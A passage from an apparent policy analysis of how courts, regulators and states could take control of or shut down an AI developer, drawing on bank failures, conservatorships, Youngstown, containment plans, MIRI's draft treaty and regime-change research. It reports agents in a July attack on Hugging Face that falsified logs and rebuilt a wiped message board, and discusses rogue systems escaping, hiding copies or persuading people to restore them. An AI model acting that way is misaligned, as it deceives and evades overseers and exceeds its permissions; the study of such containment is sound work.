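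Evidence of failure also took much longer to accumulate than an AI emergency would allow. The court appointed the receiver five years after the prisoners sued. A judge could act faster against a company that had openly defied an injunction, but would still have to hear the company's side first, except in the most urgent cases.

Courts have also taken over healthy companies when nobody could settle who was in charge. The two owners who ran TransPerfect, a profitable translation business, fell out so badly that the company could not make basic decisions. In 2015 a Delaware judge put a custodian in charge and ordered a sale, and one of the owners bought the company in 2018. Both OpenAI entities are Delaware corporations, as the Florida Attorney General noted in a June complaint. A Delaware court's power to appoint a custodian could therefore help if rival directors each claimed to control OpenAI,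 but not if a united board had lost control of its systems.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Bank regulators can replace whoever controls a bank within hours. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday, about a quarter of all deposits, and asked to withdraw roughly $100 billion more the next day.

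California's bank regulator closed the bank on Friday morning and appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver. The FDIC insures deposits up to $250,000, but most of the bank's deposits exceeded that limit. The FDIC tried to sell the bank over the weekend and failed. On Sunday the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC agreed to protect all depositors, using an exception for failures that threaten the wider financial system.

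On Monday 13 March the FDIC moved the deposits and nearly all the assets into a bridge bank, a temporary bank that it controlled, and put Tim Mayopoulos, a former chief executive of Fannie Mae, in charge. Customers could use their money again that morning. Another bank, First Citizens, agreed to buy the deposits and loans on 26 March and opened the branches under its own management the next day. It paid $16.5 billion less than the loans' face value, and about $90 billion of securities and other assets stayed with the FDIC. The FDIC initially estimated its own loss at about $20 billion. The failed bank's senior managers lost their jobs, and its shareholders lost almost everything.

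This took 17 days because the law had already given the regulators what they needed. It lets them close a bank that is insolvent or cannot pay its depositors. They had an administrator whose staff had closed hundreds of banks, and money from the FDIC's insurance fund, which banks pay into and which held about $128 billion at the end of 2022. They found a buyer because thousands of other firms know how to run a bank.

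AI law has none of these for a removal. The triggers in the federal kill switch bill would let an official order a shutdown, but not replace the company's managers. A good trigger would also be difficult to write. Banking law has one of the most precise. It normally requires regulators to take over a bank within 90 days once its tangible capital falls to 2 per cent of its assets. Silicon Valley Bank failed before it officially crossed that line, so regulators relied on their broader powers. An AI trigger based on a count of incidents might also miss the dangerous company, or encourage companies to report fewer incidents.

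No agency has a team ready to run an AI developer, and no industry fund would pay for one. An administrator would have to pay for chips, electricity and salaries from the first day. Developers that rely on new investment to cover these costs could run short of cash as soon as investors heard that a judge had replaced the management.

A sale would probably also put strategic systems in fewer hands, because most of the few firms able to run a leading developer are its rivals. It might leave the danger in place too. First Citizens could buy the loans without the securities, but a model's useful abilities and dangerous dispositions are in the same weights, so a buyer would get both.

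Congress could copy parts of the system before solving all of these problems. Large banks must file plans for their orderly failure, known as living wills. An AI developer could file a similar plan naming the people needed to keep its essential services running, the contracts an administrator would have to renew and the customers who could not tolerate an interruption. It could also pay into a fund in advance. These steps would be useful even if regulators only ever wanted to pause the company.

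### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

A receiver usually sells a bank or winds it up. In a conservatorship, a public authority temporarily controls a firm to preserve it. Conservatorship looks better suited to an AI company that hospitals or government offices depend on, but it can last a very long time.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from banks so that the banks can lend again. In July 2008, with both close to failure, Congress gave a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, the power to take them over. The agency did so on 6 September with the consent of their boards. It replaced both chief executives and took over the powers of the directors and shareholders, though the shareholders kept their stock. The Treasury promised money to keep the companies solvent in return for preferred shares and the right to buy 79.9 per cent of the ordinary shares.

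Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called the arrangement a "time out" that would let the next Congress decide what to do with the companies. Congress never did, and both were still in conservatorship in late 2025, more than 17 years later. By 2019 they had drawn about $191 billion from the Treasury and paid it about $300 billion. Under a 2012 change, nearly all their profits went to the Treasury, so they could not build the capital they needed to leave conservatorship. Shareholders sued, and in 2021 the Supreme Court held that the agency had acted within its statutory powers.

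The companies survived, and the mortgage market kept working. But the law set no deadline for the agency to return them, and no one who could end the arrangement had a pressing reason to. A government running an AI developer would have even stronger reasons to stay in charge, because it would control the models as well as the profits. An AI conservatorship should therefore expire after a fixed period unless Congress votes to extend it, although the company might still not be ready to run itself by then.

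### What the president can do alone

In a national emergency, the president might want to take over an AI developer without waiting for Congress. Officials would probably look first to the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and fill them ahead of others, and direct how scarce materials, services and facilities are used for national defence. It also allows government loans and purchases, and lets officials demand information. President Biden used this last power in a 2023 executive order that required developers to report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

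The act does not let the president take ownership of a company or replace its managers. The original version allowed the government to requisition some property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953. The power over contracts is also limited, because Commerce Department rules let a company refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. OpenAI could have invoked this rule if the government had ordered the unreleased research model behind the July attack. It is less certain whether officials could make a company change the safeguards on a model it sells. This matters because the Pentagon has already fought Anthropic over the company's limits on military use.

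A president who went further would face the precedent set by *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman feared a shortage of weapons. He ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them on the government's behalf. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Truman had no power to do this without authority from Congress.

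Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in Youngstown is the usual guide for later cases. He wrote that the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its will. In 1947 Congress had rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes, which counted against Truman. Lawyers for an AI company could make a similar argument from the lapse of the requisition power in 1953. The government would reply that Congress was thinking about factories and could not have foreseen a system that could spread through computer networks. A court might accept a seizure lasting a few hours on that basis, but Youngstown makes a longer one hard to defend.

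If California tried to buy an AI developer with customers around the world by compulsory purchase, it would probably face the objection that this would interfere with commerce between states. In 1982, the state's Supreme Court held that Oakland could in principle use compulsory purchase on a football team, the Raiders, even though most of what the city wanted was intangible. But a lower court stopped the purchase in 1985 because it would have interfered with interstate commerce.

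Charity law gives the state another possible route. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* claims that the attorney general could ensure that OpenAI's charitable assets are transferred to independent non-profits. If a court transferred the OpenAI Foundation's control of the company in this way, the company would have a new controller without the state having to own anything. The court would first need proof that the charity had broken its duties, and Bonta's lawsuit relies on other laws.

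### The price of control

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. Courts normally award the market value, based on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. Buying a leading AI company at that price would be extremely expensive, but Porcaro argues the government might get control for much less.

He starts with an imaginary company that has 100 million shares worth $2 each. Taking all of them would cost the government $200 million, but taking 51 per cent would cost $102 million and still let it appoint the board, which could then replace the managers. At Anthropic's target valuation of $1.4 trillion, the same 51 per cent would cost $714 billion.

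Taking control can cost the government even less when a company separates votes from profits. Anthropic has two special shares that elect the whole board but carry no claim on profits. If the government took only those, it would control the company, and the other shareholders would keep nearly everything that has a market price. Porcaro thinks the government would probably owe some compensation, because control of Anthropic is worth something, but perhaps far less than $1.4 trillion. Ordinary shareholders might have a weak claim to compensation, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose managers may put its purpose ahead of profits, and it warns in its share filing that the trust may act against investors' interests.

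Porcaro calls this a fairly novel approach that a court might view with scepticism. The president would still need authority from Congress, as in Youngstown. Shareholders could claim a higher price, since buyers of whole companies usually pay extra for control. They could also argue that taking the votes had in effect taken their investment. Porcaro thinks this argument would be stronger if the government shut the company down than if it ran the business much as before.

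Anthropic's own rules also weaken the plan. The founders' share lapses if too few of them stay, so they could probably eliminate it by resigning. The government would then hold only the trust's share, which is enough to dismiss a chief executive but gives no general control over shareholder votes. Its lawyers would need to study the company's charter closely before judging whether the purchase was worthwhile.

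### Would anyone stay to run it?

Engineers could leave even if a new controller had a valid court order. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to resign in 2023 after its own board dismissed Sam Altman, and an outsider appointed by a judge or the government could meet more resistance. California law voids most noncompete agreements, so rivals could hire the staff immediately.

Resignations would hamper an administrator who wanted to rebuild the company much more than one who wanted to stop it. Keeping models switched off takes a few people who know where the copies are. Running an existing model for customers takes considerably more people, and developing a safer successor may require most of the research staff.

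Administrators can also give employees a reason to stay. The FDIC offered Silicon Valley Bank's employees 45 days' work at one and a half times their pay, and found a buyer well within that time. Sawyer avoided the problem in 1952 by keeping the steel companies' managers. Neither solution fully suits an AI company. AI researchers often have much of their wealth in company shares, so a temporary pay rise may mean little to them, and keeping the managers makes no sense if they are the reason for the intervention. A seizure of the kind Porcaro describes would at least leave employees with their shares, though the price could fall sharply.

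The reason for the removal probably matters too. Staff may welcome a receiver if they believe the chief executive has seized the board's powers, but they are less likely to accept one if they think a politician is punishing the company. A court that publishes its evidence has a better chance of keeping staff than an official who relies on a secret letter.

Finding an administrator who understands the systems may be even harder. Sillen had run hospitals and Mayopoulos had run Fannie Mae, so neither had to learn the business from the people he was replacing. Few people have managed a leading AI laboratory, and most of them work for the company in question or for a competitor. An outsider would depend on staff to explain what a training run could do, and some of them might still be loyal to the old leaders. The company's AI systems could help explain, but the administrator may be there to investigate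 those same systems.

A court could reduce the problem by choosing the administrator and a small technical team in advance and letting them rehearse with the company, as bank regulators do with large banks. It could also limit the appointment's scope. A receiver who only approves training runs and internal deployments needs to understand much less than one who runs the whole company, and gives most engineers no reason to leave.

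## What if the controller refuses or cannot comply?

A court order or a new chief executive achieves little if the person running an AI system refuses to comply, or if no one can control the system any longer. Outsiders can then try to withhold what the system needs to run. If the system is in a country whose government won't act, foreign governments may consider sabotage or even bombing.

### What outsiders can withhold

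A model needs chips and electricity to run, and a network connection to affect anything beyond its data centre. Most developers rent at least some of their computing power, so they depend on companies that could refuse to serve them.

| What the system needs | Who can withhold it | How quickly | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Cloud provider or the building's owner | Minutes to hours | The developer may own the site or have copies elsewhere |
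| Power | Utility or grid operator | Minutes, plus however long the backup supply lasts | On-site generators; other customers on the same supply |
| Network | Internet providers and cable owners | Hours | The model can keep running inside the building |
| New chips | Nvidia and other suppliers | Months | Chips already delivered keep working |

A cloud provider can usually act fastest and most precisely, because it can switch off one customer's machines and leave everyone else's running. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler over violent posts, after about a day's notice, and Parler was offline for about a month. But a customer with warning can move its data. In September 2025, Microsoft cut an Israeli military intelligence unit off from some cloud services after press reports that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls there. By then the unit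 had reportedly moved the recordings elsewhere. A controller who planned to defy the authorities would probably move a model's weights too, so a provider should disconnect the machines before telling the customer.

Cutting the power is cruder, and most data centres have backup batteries and diesel generators. A 2025 Texas law makes it somewhat more practical by requiring new sites that use at least 75 megawatts to install equipment that lets the grid operator disconnect them during a severe power shortage. Officials could use similar equipment in an AI emergency if the law allowed it. Disconnection from the grid would not stop a data centre that makes its own electricity, and xAI has run its own gas turbines at its sites around Memphis. xAI's parent company, SpaceX, also owns the satellite internet network Starlink, so outsiders can withhold less from xAI than from a developer that rents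 everything.

Disconnecting the network is often a better first step. A system without internet access can't attack other companies or copy itself to their machines, and investigators can still examine it. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the US president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. No president has used it against the internet, and a judge might doubt that one company's runaway system amounts to a threat of war.

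Chip suppliers can do the least in an emergency. They can refuse to sell more chips or service old ones, but this takes months to have an effect. Nvidia, the largest supplier, said in 2025 that its chips have no kill switch and should not have one, because hackers could exploit it.

Suppliers would need clear orders before doing any of this. A utility that cut off a data centre because of a rumour could face huge damages claims. A supplier may also have its own interest in who runs a developer, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023. The AI Kill Switch Act puts its duties on the company that runs the model, so Congress would probably have to add a clause that lets officials give orders to suppliers and protects those that comply.

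### Accidents and adversaries

When a developer wants to stop its system but can't, the right response depends on why. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, separates accidental from adversarial losses of control. In an accidental case, no system is trying to escape. AI systems might react to one another too fast for people to intervene, as trading programs do in a sudden market crash, or people might depend on AI so heavily that they can't turn it off. In an adversarial case, a system deliberately works against its overseers and adapts to what they do.

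Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents. These preset automatic stops slow systems down or separate them and then reset quickly, like trading halts when share prices plunge. If a breaker fails, the systems should end up disconnected. Against an adversary, he recommends escalation, in which officials authorise increasingly severe steps and keep each one in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

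| Class | Circuit breakers for accidents | Escalation against an adversary | Harm from the containment itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic shutdown inside one company or data centre | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems | Little effect on critical infrastructure |
| 1 | Emergency orders from regulators; splitting up national networks | Closing groups of data centres; cutting networks; joint action by several countries | Severe, especially to supply chains |
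| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries, though a false alarm would be catastrophic | Shutting down power and industry | Probably billions of people with disrupted food, water or medical care |

Under his rule, containment is justified only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as containment would do. As in the earlier formula, the threshold should be higher if containment might fail. If a shutdown has a one in four chance of working, the threshold should be four times as high.

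The July attack on Hugging Face would be class 0, because OpenAI could stop its agents without closing anything beyond its own clusters. It is harder to say whether the attack was accidental or adversarial. The agents were trying to pass a test, which suggests an accident, but they falsified logs and built a new message board after OpenAI wiped the old one. A circuit breaker that disconnected them for a day and then reset would probably have changed little.

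Officials also have to neutralise the threat before they lift containment. Otherwise, Gruetzemacher warns, they will face the same threat again, and the system may have learned from its failed attempt. After an accident, it may be enough to disable whatever let the systems coordinate, then restart them in a limited "safe mode". An adversarial system might leave dormant copies of itself on other machines or persuade someone to restore it. The surest remedy is to maintain containment indefinitely or replace the affected networks and computers, but he doubts that governments would do either except after an almost existential disaster.

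Every day of class 1 or class 2 containment adds to the harm, so leaders will be tempted to declare the threat over too soon. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to prepare food, medicine and power supplies that could withstand a shutdown. These preparations would also make leaders more willing to order a shutdown.

### When a system has spread worldwide

In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three measures the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice. The measures are meant for a system that has spread around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government.

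One option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Nobody can know beforehand how much equipment would survive, because buildings and modern devices have some protection. The pulse could wreck power grids that people need to stay alive and to keep fighting the system. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

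Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but the internet has no central switch. Many companies and several governments would have to act together, and a capable system might find routes they missed. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system, and people would then have to find and delete it without using the internet to coordinate.

Vermeer thinks that specialised AI might work better, though no one has built it for this purpose. One type would compete with the rogue system for computing power, and another would hunt it down and delete it. A tightly restricted hunter might lose to an unrestricted opponent, but one with enough freedom to win might itself escape. Vermeer thinks the hunter would have one advantage, because its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to steal its computing power.

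He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, and that governments should concentrate on prevention and on agreeing plans with other countries before a crisis. He excluded local measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres, which he expects to work better when officials know where the system is. Officials are most likely to know this in the first hours, before the system has spread.

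### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists expect governments to attack a rival's AI project before anyone loses control of it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Rivals have reason to disable the project whether or not the state can keep control of the AI, because losing control would endanger every country and keeping it could let the state dominate them. A state that expects such an attack has reason not to race. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

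The argument depends on sabotage being much easier than defence. A rival could begin by spying, then secretly interfere with training, openly launch cyberattacks on data centres, and finally bomb them or threaten other targets. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. To stop the standoff from turning into war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear how they would escalate, build large data centres far from cities, and let rivals inspect them so that ordinary commercial services do not become targets.

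In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Michael Mazarr doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Spies are unlikely to learn enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which an attack becomes necessary. The threat might even push a state to race faster, because superintelligence could protect it from attack. Mazarr fears that both sides would watch each other with near-paranoia, ready to strike over a misreading.

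*Superintelligence Strategy* contains partial replies. It argues that bombing is probably unnecessary because cyberattacks could ruin a training run, and that inspections could supply information that spies miss. The reply about bombing is fairly persuasive, but a threshold would still be hard to define. Covert sabotage also has a weakness as a deterrent. Training runs often go wrong on their own, which helps a saboteur stay hidden, but a state that blames bad luck for a failed run will try again.

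The two sides disagree most about how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that AI could automate its own development and give one state an overwhelming lead. Mazarr expects many small steps, with some fields advancing long before others, so that no single moment would justify a strike. If he is wrong, a state that followed his advice might wait too long.

Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and he wants to hide, disperse and harden data centres so that they are harder to destroy. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would also rather make American AI more resilient than slow anyone's progress. Supporters of resilience should take seriously that hidden and scattered data centres would also be harder for a country's own government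 to shut down if a system escaped there.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a global halt to the most advanced AI development, also rejects a standoff based on sabotage. Its *Summary* argues that such a standoff could lead to war, and that states might still build uncontrollable systems for economic reasons. MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" first, meaning the technology, laws and institutions they would need to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere.

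### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI has drafted a treaty for this purpose, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In a conference version by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in one place would also have to keep it in a monitored facility. The ban is strict enough to cover a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train.

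The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of its Executive Council. A state accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could call an inspection, and the state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring or the surrender of chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

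These actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A member could take them against any state, including one outside the treaty, given credible evidence that the state was breaking the treaty's rules in order to build superintelligence, or was about to. The action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the member must first try milder measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacker may not annex territory or change the target's government, and must publish its aims, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate for a strike that meets these terms.

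The limits would make a strike easier to judge, but the council would review it after the damage was done. Inspections require consensus on the council, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its intelligence services and decide alone whether to attack. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

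### What the UN Charter allows

MIRI bases the Protective Actions in its proposed treaty on the right of self-defence, but existing law permits much less than the treaty would. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. Using force in a country with its government's consent does not normally break this rule. Without consent, a state needs authority from the Security Council or must act in self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs".

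When a developer has lost control of its systems, the simplest route is to get its government's consent to foreign help, because that government has good reason to want it. Foreign engineers or cloud companies would then probably be more useful than foreign troops.

The Security Council can act against any "threat to the peace", a phrase it has read broadly enough to cover the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. It could therefore treat an escaped AI system as such a threat, and the Charter lets it order states to cut economic ties and communications before it authorises force. But any permanent member can veto these measures, and most of the leading AI developers are in two of the permanent members, the United States and China.

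Self-defence is harder to justify. The International Court of Justice has held that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks. A system that killed many people by sabotaging hospitals or power grids might qualify. The attack on Hugging Face would not, because it killed nobody and did no known physical damage. Even after a grave attack, the victim would have to justify striking a country that had neither ordered nor wanted the attack. The United States and some other governments claim a right to attack armed groups in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop them, but many governments reject this claim.

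Many lawyers accept that a state may defend itself against an attack that is about to happen. The case for using force against a training run that might produce a dangerous system months later is much weaker. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that the speed and scale of the danger may require earlier action. But a government that accepted this reasoning would have trouble objecting if a rival used it, for example if China cited it to justify bombing an American data centre. Signing the proposed treaty would not settle the matter, because a treaty cannot bind states that have not joined it, and the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

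### Osirak and Iran

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedents. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel claimed self-defence. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a violation of the UN Charter.

The raid destroyed the reactor but did not end Iraq's nuclear ambitions. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources to show that the attack prompted Iraq to start a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Without the reactor, Iraq had to take a slower and more difficult technical route, but ten years later it was almost able to build a bomb. The 1991 war and the inspections that followed stopped the programme.

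Defenders of the raid can reasonably reply that Iraq might have built a nuclear weapon sooner with a working reactor. But the finding is a warning for anyone planning to bomb an AI project, because a government whose companies had been training models in large, visible data centres could respond by moving the work to secret military sites.

MIRI cites the American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998 as another precedent, but the outcome weakens the case for such strikes. UN inspectors left just before the bombing, and their successors did not arrive for almost four years. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had given up its nuclear programme in 1991. The bombing thus helped to keep out inspectors who could have shown how little was left.

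Covert sabotage has a mixed record too. Stuxnet, a computer program that the United States and Israel reportedly created, destroyed roughly 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and went on to enrich far more uranium. The program also spread to computers in other countries, which is a worrying precedent for releasing software to hunt a rogue AI.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later with attacks on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The bombing badly damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium. But the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the attacks began, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

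The attacks set back Iran's programme but left the attackers knowing less about its most dangerous part, the highly enriched uranium. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after the attacks, and the inspectors left. They later returned to some undamaged sites, but by November 2025 they had not checked the uranium for five months. The agency reported that it had lost "continuity of knowledge", its unbroken record of where the material was. It could not confirm how much was buried under rubble, still in storage or somewhere else.

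### What a strike does to a model

Uranium at least cannot be copied, so a government that found all 440.9 kilograms would know it had the whole stockpile. But it could not be sure it had found every copy of a model's weights.

Bombing a data centre can delay the training of a new model because it destroys chips, which are expensive and slow to replace. But developers save copies of unfinished models during training, so an interrupted run could resume elsewhere if someone had enough chips. The delay may also achieve less than it seems to, because research can reduce the computing power that training needs. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that trend continued through a two-year delay, training a model to the same level of ability would need only about a ninth as much computing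 power.

A strike achieves much less against a finished model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. DeepSeek-R1's weights take up about 700 gigabytes, and a single server with eight high-end chips can run them. MIRI's treaty would not require monitoring of a server that small. Scher and colleagues recognise that a dangerous model, once trained, would require controls on its use as well as on training, and that the controls on use would be more invasive.

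Bombing makes most sense in the rare case where the attacker knows that a dangerous system exists in only one place, that no one can cut off its power or network, and that the host government will not help. If copies exist elsewhere, bombing one site may only cause their holders to hide them better. It also leaves the people who gave the orders in charge unless the attacker then removes them by force, a much larger undertaking. Even a successful strike could destroy the logs that show where copies went, or kill the engineers who know how to stop them.

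## What has happened when armed intervention removed a ruler?

No state has yet used force to remove the people running an AI developer, but states have removed one another's rulers often enough for political scientists to study the results. Peceny (2014), in *Article Review 26*, describes a dataset of 107 cases, from Austria's overthrow of a revolutionary government in southern Italy in 1821 to the American overthrow of Saddam Hussein in 2003. Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten, who compiled it, count a case when one state forces out another's effective leader and the target country remains formally independent.

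Research on foreign-imposed regime change has a persistent selection problem because interveners choose their targets. The countries they attack are usually already hostile to them, and many are poor or unstable, so these countries would probably have had more wars and coups than others even without intervention. Researchers try to correct for this by comparing each target with similar countries, but they can only account for differences that someone has measured.

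### Relations with the intervener

Interveners often remove a ruler because they see him as a threat, so they want to know whether removing him will make them safer. *Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) examined every period of peace that followed a ceasefire between warring states from 1914 to 2001. Peace lasted longer if the winner had replaced the loser's government. This effect faded over time if the winner had installed a puppet, but not if it had imposed a democracy. The strength of the ceasefire agreement made almost no difference to how long peace lasted.

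Each pair of states in this study had just fought a war against each other, which makes the cases easier to compare. But a winner that can replace a government has usually won outright, and a badly beaten country may be unable to start another war whoever governs it. Lo and colleagues also tested for changes in the balance of power, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

Downes and O'Rourke (2016), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, reached a less favourable result. Using data from 1816 to 2000, they compared pairs of states in which one had overthrown the other's government with pairs in which neither had. Their data include 95 successful open interventions, 25 successful covert ones and 32 failed covert ones. They counted threats, displays of force and fighting as conflict. Conflict became more likely over the next five or ten years when the intervener had only installed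 a new leader, but less likely when it had returned a deposed leader to power. Setting up new institutions made no clear difference.

These figures come from Hashimoto (2017), *Poisoned Chalice or Just Poison?*, a review by one of the researchers behind the more favourable study. He points out that the increases in conflict are small, between half a percentage point and two points a year, and considers it reasonable to conclude that regime change has virtually no effect on conflict. But two extra points a year could add up to as much as 18 points over a decade, which would matter to a country that intervened to make itself safer.

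Hashimoto's objection about selection is more serious. Pairs of states in which one overthrows the other's government are already unusually hostile. Downes and O'Rourke controlled for nine or ten other factors, but these predict conflict poorly, and nobody has good data on factors such as a leader's determination. The data they used also omit open interventions that failed. So it is hard to tell how much of the later conflict came from the regime change and how much from the hostility that led to it.

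The two studies are compatible because they answer different questions. Once a state has won a war, replacing the enemy's government seems to keep the peace better than leaving it in place. That does not mean a state at peace will improve its relations with a rival by overthrowing the rival's government.

### Democracy and civil war

Monten and Downes (2013), in *Forced to Be Free?*, tested whether 70 regime changes in the twentieth century made the target countries more democratic. On average, these countries gained little democracy compared with similar ones that had no intervention. Even interveners that held elections and built other democratic institutions had little success unless the country was already fairly rich, socially homogeneous and experienced in representative government.

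Peceny notes that efforts to build institutions had a strong positive relationship with democracy across all 6,618 observations in the data. The relationship became much weaker when Monten and Downes compared the targets only with similar countries. If the efforts had no effect, chance would still produce a relationship as strong as this weaker one up to one time in ten, while researchers usually want a figure of one in twenty or less. The matched comparison deserves more weight because it deals better with selection, but it doesn't settle whether the efforts promote democracy.

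Peceny also questions the choice of cases. The dataset omits the intervention that ended Bosnia's civil war, and El Salvador, where American pressure helped to liberalise an allied government without deposing its leader. Including such cases might make intervention look better, but the dataset also omits many failed attempts, such as American support for rebels in Angola, and including those would make it look worse.

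Removing only the leader has the worst record. Downes and Monten explain in *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* that leaders installed from abroad often have little support at home and don't want to risk losing an election. The Shah of Iran gained power this way in 1953 and ruled as a dictator until a revolution in 1979. Restoring an earlier democratic government works much better, as in France, Belgium and the Netherlands after the Second World War. But these countries had been democracies until the German occupation, so their recovery is weak evidence that outsiders can create a democracy.

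In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes (2023) studies cases from the past two centuries and finds that regime change makes civil war in the target country more likely and makes its leaders more likely to lose power violently. Carlos Castillo Armas, whom the United States helped to install in Guatemala in 1954, was shot dead by one of his own guards three years later.

Civil wars since 1920 were eight times as likely to start after a foreign power had imposed a new government at the end of a war, according to research described in *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change*, an E-International Relations essay by Dan Reiter, who took part in the research. The figure is a ratio, so it does not show how often civil war follows. Downes and Monten note that weak and poor states are the easiest to overthrow. These states are more prone to civil war anyway, so the intervention may not have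 caused all of the increase.

### The army and the two masters

Downes proposes two mechanisms. The first is that the old army may break up when its government falls. Thousands of soldiers lose their pay and status but keep their weapons and training, and some of them start an insurgency. The new government then has too few troops to stop them. Reiter adds that when the civil servants who ran the water and electricity supply have gone, the government cannot provide basic services, and insurgents win support more easily. Both happened in Iraq after 2003.

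Downes's other mechanism explains why an installed leader may turn against the intervener, or the public against the leader. The leader needs the intervener's support to stay in power and the cooperation of people at home to govern, but the two often want different things. Downes and O'Rourke (2018), in *The Trump administration wants regime change in Iran*, describe such leaders as having "two masters". People at home may rebel if the leader pleases the foreign power, which may in turn try to replace a leader who pleases them, as it did the previous one.

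In May 1997 Rwanda helped Laurent-Désiré Kabila overthrow President Mobutu Sese Seko of Congo. A Rwandan officer led Kabila's army, and many Congolese came to see their new president as a foreign puppet. In July 1998 Kabila ordered the Rwandan troops to leave. Within days Rwanda was backing a new rebellion against him, which grew into a war involving several other African states.

### Panama, 1989

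The outcome also depends on who takes over. In Panama, the United States removed General Manuel Noriega, who controlled the country through its military, the Panama Defence Forces. It installed Guillermo Endara, who had a much better claim to office. Endara, the opposition candidate, had won the May 1989 presidential election by about three to one, according to independent counts, but Noriega's government annulled the result.

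The United States invaded Panama on 20 December with about 27,000 troops. Endara took the oath of office on an American base as the attack began, and Noriega surrendered two weeks later. The fighting killed 23 American soldiers and, by most estimates, several hundred Panamanians. Looters emptied shops in the capital for days because nobody was policing the streets. Although Endara had won the election, most governments considered the invasion unlawful, and the UN General Assembly condemned it.

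Endara's government dissolved the Defence Forces and built a police force largely from their former members. American troops helped put down a mutiny by some of these officers in December 1990. Panama held its next presidential election on schedule in 1994. The candidate of Noriega's old party won, and Endara handed over power peacefully.

Panama had advantages that are rare elsewhere. Voters had already chosen a successor, and the United States already had troops in the country because of the canal. The break-up of the army could easily have produced an insurgency, but many of its members joined the new police, and American soldiers were nearby when some of them rebelled.

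### Libya, 2011

Removing Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, left nobody able to control the country. An uprising against him began in February 2011, and his forces attacked the rebels. In March the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians but ruled out a foreign occupation. NATO aircraft bombed Gaddafi's forces for seven months. Rebels took Tripoli, the capital, in August and killed Gaddafi on 20 October. NATO ended its operation 11 days later.

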